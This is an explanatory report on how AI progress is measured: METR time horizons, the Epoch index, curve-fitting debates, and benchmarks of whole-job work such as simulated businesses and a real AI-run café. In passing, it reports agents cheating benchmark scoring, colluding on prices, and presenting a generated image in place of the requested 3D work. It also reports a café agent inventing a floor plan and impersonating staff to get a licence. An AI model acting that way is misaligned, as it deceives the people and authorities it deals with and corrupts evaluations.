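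The risk of failure can fall in the combined data without falling within any single task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry 0.1%. Over the first hundred steps, about 36% of attempts fail. The surviving attempts are mostly on the easier tasks, so only about 25% of them fail over the next hundred, even though the risk at each step of a given task hasn't changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of the kind METR uses cannot rule it out.

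Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR for tasks on which a model has a 50% chance of success. The model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. If every such task were a coin toss, a model that tried each one six times would get the same result every time on about 3% of them, whereas METR's rule implies at least two thirds.

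Other analyses that Zhao cites agree. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Another analysis found that the 50% horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when a model had to succeed four times in a row. It would have been four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were alike and the failure rate were constant. Success depends heavily on which task the model gets, and less on luck than the simple formula assumes.

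Differences between tasks also affect what a horizon means. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss that accounts for these differences, in which the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a typical task of a given length or all tasks of that length together.

Zhao used repeated attempts to account for differences between tasks and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five leading models in METR's earlier data, the results suggest that the risk rises, under several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Alternatively, tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for AI. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

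Sinha and colleagues ran a simple experiment of that kind. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and the models had only to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns, without planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy at each step fell as the task went on, even for models that were perfect at the first step. This was partly because models were more likely to make a mistake when the text before them contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but models that reasoned before each answer were largely free of it. The steps are therefore not independent, at least in work this simple.

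The formula therefore predicts the right direction but the wrong numbers. A model with fewer errors can do longer work, but *p* varies from task to task and sometimes changes within a task, so progress is uneven. As a model improves, it goes from never completing some tasks of a given length to always completing them, while it still fails at others of the same length. Extra attempts can help with a task that the model sometimes completes, provided that someone can recognise the success, but not with the third of tasks that it never completes. This uneven progress fits a count of functions by task better than the idea that every task gradually becomes more reliable.

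### Sudden abilities and scoring rules

Researchers have disputed for several years whether new abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In several families of models, accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose sharply beyond a certain size. Many readers took this as a sign that scaling could produce unexpected abilities, some of them dangerous.

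Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. Most appeared under rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. The score is 3% at *p* = 0.5, 33% at 0.8 and 77% at 0.95, so accuracy on each digit can improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then climbs. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for answers that were close, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

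Current benchmarks still involve a choice between giving partial credit and counting only fully correct answers. Artificial Analysis reports both scores for GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents and a grader checks each answer against about 13 criteria on average. The first score is the share of criteria met, and the second is the share of answers that meet every criterion. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, about 52% of its answers would meet them all. At 99% per criterion, that would rise to 88%. The same improvement would raise the first score by 4 points and the second by 36.

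Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden jump in a score need not reflect a sudden change inside the model. The jump can still be real for the person using it. A customer who needs correct invoices can't use one with a wrong digit, so an all-or-nothing score reflects what the model is worth to them, and a smooth gain in quality can bring them a new function quite quickly. A score that gives credit for each correct digit is more useful for forecasting, because it can show that the model is getting closer while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero.

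Computer use is an example of such a change. Stanford HAI reports that the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of the human rate. As with reproducing published studies, a rise of that size can make an agent worth using, at least for someone who can easily undo its failures. But *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* found in March that agents were still so slow at using a computer that most people would rather do the task themselves. Speed hardly mattered for an agent left to work for six hours if nobody was waiting for the result.

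## What the trend curves show and how far they can be trusted

A single benchmark such as OSWorld covers one kind of work, and models soon approach full marks on most benchmarks. To judge whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up or slowing down, researchers need a measure that can keep rising for years. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, have lasted longer than most, and neither had levelled off by late 2026.

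### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating models by task length, because a percentage score cannot go above 100% but there are always longer tasks to try. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks, giving them the same instructions as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times in the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates.

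An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

If *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* = 0.8, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons are 59 and 15 minutes, so its β is about 1, and the curve gives it a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

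METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew it would probably be quicker.

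The estimates below come from METR (2026), except the last, which Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
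| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is growth of about 3.6 times a year. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, or about 7 times a year, and 89 days for those released since 2024, or about 17 times a year.

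METR published its newest estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

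These rates depend partly on which tasks METR uses. When it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Because older models were rated lower and newer ones higher, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Both figures describe very fast growth, but the difference between them is as large as some of the changes in pace that people argue about.

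### Running out of hard tasks

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it doesn't to locate the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could rule out a low horizon but had little evidence to rule out a very high one. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical accident.

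METR also knew least about the long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

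Some people took this to mean that AI had outgrown the test, but Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that this was true only at 50% success, which is a low bar, and that METR's tasks still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. The 80% horizon was also better measured than the 50% horizon and closer to what most users need. For the best public models of early 2026, METR gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, with a range of 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The top of the first range is 12 times the bottom, compared with about three times for the second. METR reports that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so choosing the 80% figure makes AI look less capable but not slower to improve.

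For its November report, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a working week in software and still fail at a much shorter task of another kind.

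Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most office workers. A computer scores METR's original tasks, none involves other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

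Bias in the tasks affects the level of the curve more than its slope. If METR's tasks made every model's horizon look ten times too long, the doubling time would still be right unless the bias grew. Naam thinks it is growing, based on figures from inside Google and OpenAI, where agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 and 16 minutes. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

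### Many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks are useful for only a short time, so Epoch AI links them together. Suppose an old model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and a new model has scores on B and C. Their scores on B show how much better the new model is. Given that difference, their scores on A and C show how much harder C is than A. With enough overlap, Epoch can place every model and benchmark on one scale, even though no model has been tested on all the benchmarks.

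The method, called item response theory, comes from the design of school examinations. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so somebody has to choose them. When Epoch AI built a mathematics index for comparison, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, to match the main index. As a rule of thumb that Naam cites, five points on the main index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon.

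From April 2024, the top score on the index grew almost twice as fast as it had in the two years before. In April 2026 Epoch examined whether progress had really sped up. It used its main index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight curve shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

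They judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. They fitted it to the models released up to some date, measured its error over the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This guards against the common mistake of trusting a flexible curve that fits old data closely but forecasts badly. They also checked that companies' more frequent releases weren't creating a false impression of speed.

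Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the study established that progress had accelerated but not how the acceleration would continue.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. But the three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The results therefore fit Ruthenis's expectation that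 training on verifiable tasks would carry over poorly to others, though they contradict the idea that progress has slowed.

### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, which includes some of its internal tests. A straight line through eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rises by 13.6 points a year. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, a score the line would not reach for about another five months. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only 1.0 point above it, which is within the usual error.

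In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for the jump. One data point barely changes a trend, and Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index, so it might just have caught up. Mythos might also have been an unusually large model. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as big. A company that makes one such leap gets some of its future progress early but can't make the same leap every few months. Todd also considers whether AI had started to learn general skills for working as an agent, or was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive, but doubts the second of these.

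Opus 4.7's score fits the explanation based on size if Opus 4.7 was a smaller model. But the score is weak evidence that progress had returned to its old rate, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos and so did not advance the frontier. People had to wait for models better than Mythos to find out whether the frontier was still moving faster.

METR saw unreleased models when it examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models made it hard to maintain that there had been one step at Mythos and no other change, though thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

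The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR attributes most of the change to AI-assisted research and is sure that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power does not explain it. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast.

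The whole field may have sped up less than the one company whose pace nearly doubled. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that progress at the frontier has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The newer rate is about a sixth faster. Different versions of the index may not be strictly comparable, but none of these figures shows a slowdown.

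### A curve with a ceiling

The best statistical case for levelling off is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026), which fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. This S-shaped curve starts like an exponential, grows fastest at a midpoint called the inflection, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025. If that was right, growth had been slowing for eight months by the time the paper was published.

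They wanted to show that the data fitted a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, which they still considered plausible. They did not claim to have shown that AI was levelling off.

The curve's shape allows a check on this, because a logistic curve is exactly halfway to its ceiling at the inflection, so the ceiling must be twice the value there. Ge and colleagues do not state a ceiling, but METR's figures at the time give a rough estimate. METR rated o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, at 109 minutes. The fitted curve typically passes within about five minutes of the data, so it must have been near 100 minutes at the inflection in early June. Its ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

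In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had already published a higher figure of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks. The range of uncertainty started at 110 minutes, so that result alone couldn't refute the curve. Opus 4.6 was harder to explain, since even the bottom of its range was five hours. METR's newer tasks had raised some scores, but raising the ceiling by the 55% that GPT-5 gained would bring it only to about five hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is roughly 12 times the original ceiling, so the simple logistic curve has failed.

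The logistic curve looked convincing in February partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They compared curves by squared error in minutes, and the logistic curve scored 27 against 340 for METR's exponential (lower is better). By that measure, a 20-minute error for a model that can do three-hour tasks counts far more than a tenfold error for a model that can only do tasks of a few seconds, so the newest few models largely decided the result. METR measures errors on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, that their curves have more adjustable parameters, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

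Ceilings estimated from early data are also unreliable in general, because a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential well before its inflection. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later would leave the early part looking the same. METR says it doesn't fit logistic curves because tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. For the same reason, the failure of this particular curve doesn't rule out S-shaped growth with a much higher ceiling.

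Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which progress comes from both base models and reasoning. An AI model's horizon is proportional to *b* × (1 + *c* × *r*), where *b* is the strength of the base model, *r* is the quality of its reasoning and *c* is a constant. For models that don't reason, *r* is zero. Both *b* and *r* follow logistic curves, and the fit put the inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Progress would then level off without another breakthrough of the same size.

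They prove that a product of several logistic curves behaves this way. Each component adds to the growth rate until its inflection point, then adds less and less, so overall growth slows step by step and finally stops. Growth can speed up only if a new component arrives, as reasoning did in 2024. On this account, METR's long exponential is a series of separate S-curves, and people who extend it are assuming that new breakthroughs will keep coming.

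Figures that OpenAI released in November support part of this history. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the company's base models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, hardly improved at predicting text between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* summarises the comparison. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4o and o3 were also nearly equal at predicting text but scored 127 and 149.

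The figures contradict the other part, that base models had reached a lasting plateau. OpenAI's base models began improving again with GPT-5.3, and thezvi calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. Tests in which a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning also suggest improvement. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, measured time horizons this way. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which would be a marked acceleration. That estimate is rough because Astra can do nearly all the tasks in those tests too.

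The two-part model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. At METR's old doubling time of seven months, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's time horizon of 173 minutes would have grown to about six hours by July. A ceiling at twice that, or somewhat more, would still be far below the working week METR measured in the autumn. Progress may well come in successive S-curves, but nobody has yet shown how to tell in advance when the last one has begun.

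### Whether slowing down has a fixed meaning

Ge and colleagues and METR analyzed nearly the same data but found differently shaped trends, partly because one group worked in minutes and the other in logarithms of minutes. Some critics think this problem of scale affects every claim about the pace of AI. They argue that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because its points have no natural unit. Going from 0% to 1% on a test of scientific breakthroughs, for example, might matter far more than going from 98% to 99% on a spelling test.

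Consider an imaginary series of models whose horizon doubles every four months, starting at one hour, with β equal to 1.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Doublings so far | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Chance of completing an eight-hour task | 11% | 50% | 89% | 98% |

Progress speeds up every year when measured in hours, but its rate is constant when measured in doublings. Someone who tests the models only on eight-hour tasks sees two years of large gains and then a plateau. All three rows accurately describe the same models. The last row shows why a saturated benchmark is poor evidence that AI has stopped improving.

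The Epoch index has the same problem. Its points are evenly spaced only under the S-shaped formula that links ability to the chance of a correct answer. If the top of the scale were stretched and the formula adjusted to match, the predicted test results would be the same, but progress would look faster. Epoch's finding that its index began rising faster therefore depends on that formula. The finding is more persuasive because METR's logarithmic horizon, which uses a different kind of scale, also began rising faster.

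METR's hours have the advantage of meaning something outside the benchmark, but an extra hour isn't equally hard to gain at every point on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

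Fithian's correction weakens the evidence for rapid progress before 2025 and makes the progress since then more impressive. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Lee puts o1's at 40 minutes at the end of 2024. Nearly all of that tenfold rise lies in the easy stretch, so it may have taken less improvement than the chart suggests. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours lies beyond that stretch, and the horizon grew at least as fast there.

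Money might be a better unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Dollars mean the same thing in every field, so this unit could in principle be used to compare progress in programming with progress in law. But METR has only tried it on one project and considers the cost of human labour very uncertain.

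Because there is no natural unit, whether progress is gradually slowing or accelerating depends on the scale, so anyone claiming either should say which scale they are using. If the best models stopped overtaking their predecessors, however, progress would have stopped on any scale. The natural scale for judging whether AI is gaining new functions is the number of functions, and none of these curves uses it.

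### Why none of these curves counts functions

METR's horizon and the Epoch index both track how well models perform on tasks that people chose, usually because a computer could score them. Either can rise whether models gain many new functions or few. For example, a fixed list might contain equal numbers of tasks that take one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours and so on. If agents' success depended only on task length, each doubling of the horizon would add the same number of tasks to those they could do. Exponential growth in the horizon would then mean a steady gain in functions.

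If 90% of the tasks on a list took less than a day, then once the horizon was well past a day, further doublings could add at most the remaining 10%. The count would level off while METR's curve kept rising just as steeply. Conversely, if agents learned to deal with customers or judge research ideas, they might gain dozens of functions while a chart of software tasks hardly changed.

To count new functions properly, researchers would have to draw a fixed list of tasks from a defined body of work, including tasks that are hard to score. For each task, they would have to define a usable result, how often an agent must achieve it, and how much time and money it may spend. They would then have to test every new leading model on the whole list, even the tasks that earlier models failed, and have people judge the results that a computer can't. A few years of such tests would show whether the number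 of functions gained each year was rising or falling. Ajeya Cotra's list has a similar aim, but it has only ten tasks and covers a single year.

Other attempts measure breadth without counting tasks. *A Definition of AGI* scores models separately in ten cognitive domains, such as memory and reasoning, and gives each domain equal weight, so a model can't reach a high total through mathematics and code alone. The AI capability indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, creativity and manipulation of objects, each on a five-level scale. Both can reveal a weakness that an average hides. But a domain such as reasoning contains thousands of tasks, and AI could learn to do many of them without reaching the next level.

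A recent Epoch AI study comes closer to testing a function directly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None of the models met it, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

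## How far AI is from doing whole jobs

AI now beats professionals at many separate tasks, but Epoch's study suggests that this is not enough to do a job. Other researchers have found a similar gap by having AI agents run simulated businesses, take on freelance commissions, and even manage a real café and shop. The agents still fall well short of people on most of this work, although they have improved quickly in the past year.

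### What a job adds to its tasks

Suppose an AI model can draft a supply contract, summarise a dispute and check an invoice as well as a contracts lawyer. The lawyer's job also includes deciding what needs doing first. For example, the lawyer might arrive to forty emails and no instructions, work out from the warehouse's harmless-looking question about storage space that a supplier will deliver three weeks late, and drop everything else to deal with it. In GDPval, someone has already made that decision and written the task into the prompt.

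Jobs also include exceptions. Even if a model can handle the 95 routine contracts in every 100, the company still needs someone to handle the other five.

Much of the work also depends on other people. For example, if sales wants a contract signed by Friday and finance wants a lower price, the lawyer has to find out what each would give up. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the main benchmarks of professional work don't test this. The model gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in its results, whereas people usually go back and forth with a client to establish what the client wants. The benchmarks also leave out the general policies and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind.

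Finally, employees get to know the workplace. After a year the lawyer knows which supplier is always late and whose approval really counts. Patel sees AI's inability to learn this way as its main weakness, and Narayanan expects the parts of a job that nobody can write down to stay with people longest.

It is hard to train a model to do any of this. Wiblin gives the example of a chief executive, who has to work out what deserves attention and whose decisions may take years to have an effect. Even then, nobody may know whether a decision was right, so there is no quick score to use for reinforcement learning.

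### Simulated work

In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent must find suppliers, negotiate, order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries may arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

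According to Wiblin, models finished the simulation with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000, so the later models reach about a sixth of that. The $63,000 is a calculation, not what people earned when they tried the simulation.

In a newer version, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182. The agents also began to coordinate prices, until GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum it had proposed. Because the machines competed for customers, this result isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

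The scores are an imperfect measure of business skill. The best strategy is apparently to talk suppliers into selling their goods for almost nothing, then sell only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Some recent models have earned less because their developers trained them to be more ethical, though that might make them better employees. More tellingly, the agents rarely stop to work out how to make the most money, as Wiblin would expect any sensible person to do.

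AA-Briefcase tests agents on office work instead of running a vending machine. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four invented projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. They contain 91 tasks, such as building a financial model or preparing a board presentation. The information the agent needs is scattered over nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict one another. Graders check each result against a list of requirements and compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with that of another model's work.

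At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Weaker models often missed important files or produced nothing usable. Stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement, sometimes one that appeared only in the files.

The 3% figure understates how useful the models are, because a board presentation that misses one requirement counts as a failure. An employer might be happy to correct it, especially since Fable 5 cost only about $31 per task. But someone has to find the missing requirement first, which may mean reading the same emails the model read.

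Newer models do better. By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, 158 points above Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. These ratings are relative, so they don't measure how many tasks Claude Sonnet 5.5 completes in full.

AA-Briefcase tests whether a model can find its way around an unfamiliar workplace, but not whether it learns more about that workplace over time. The model starts every task afresh, so in the sixth week of a project it has no memory of its work from the first five. It also has no colleagues who could answer a question or change their minds.

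### Real commissions

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mainly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. Clients had originally paid for most of the projects, which include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

For each project, an agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree about 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

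In October 2025 the best agent automated six of the 240 projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, or 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current models may well do better.

A better setup for the agents may explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that agents originally had only an hour per project and little relevant software. The newer agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the result or the money ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the original agents when it scored about 4%, so those two changes alone can't explain Fable 5's result.

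The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how the best agents still fail. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone looked careless. GPT-5.5 had to produce pictures of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

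The picture might fool anyone who didn't open the 3D file, and AI judges have trouble spotting this kind of problem. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety credited GPT-5.5 with completing 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 with 18.8%, two to three times the rates that people gave them, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The inflated scores are a reason to be cautious about Fable 5's very high win rate on GDPval, which was also judged by AI models.

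The index's results also make it harder to forecast the automation of jobs from METR's time horizons, because agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. They failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some illustrations and programs that would have taken a person hours.

Even a score of 100% would not show that AI could do a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with people, physical work or a long wait for results, but freelancers have to win clients, agree on a brief and respond to complaints. Brand and Burnham expect that if models mastered these benchmarks, people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers now do.

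### Projects in the real world

In the AI Village, agents pursue open-ended goals in the real world, alone or together. Wiblin lists their main achievements over one to two years. They raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 participants for an experiment and gained 98 subscribers to a newsletter.

Wiblin finds that record unimpressive, but the agents have improved. Earlier ones forgot what they were doing or became confused about their situation, and achieved almost nothing without human intervention. Newer ones are much better at keeping track of their task and situation, but they spend too much time planning rather than carrying out their plans.

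The AI Village can't show a trend, because its organisers have kept changing the models, the goals and the software. It also has no human team with the same resources for comparison, so it's unclear whether twenty-three visitors was a poor turnout or a respectable one.

### A café and a shop

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent in charge of each. People serve the customers, while the agents hire staff, order supplies and deal with the authorities.

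The café's manager is Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, hired two baristas and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It was worse at the daily routine. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order deadline on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once earlier orders drop out of that window, Mona can't take them into account when placing new ones.

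Some of Mona's other mistakes were more serious. According to Wiblin, it invented the floor plan in its application for outdoor seating. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, when caught, tried again under a different employee's name. A human manager might be fired for that, even if the café were profitable.

The café is not profitable. In its first few weeks it took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on opening costs. After roughly two months, sales had reached $10,378, or about $150 a day. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Unless those customers spend about $15 each, sales have fallen since the summer. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

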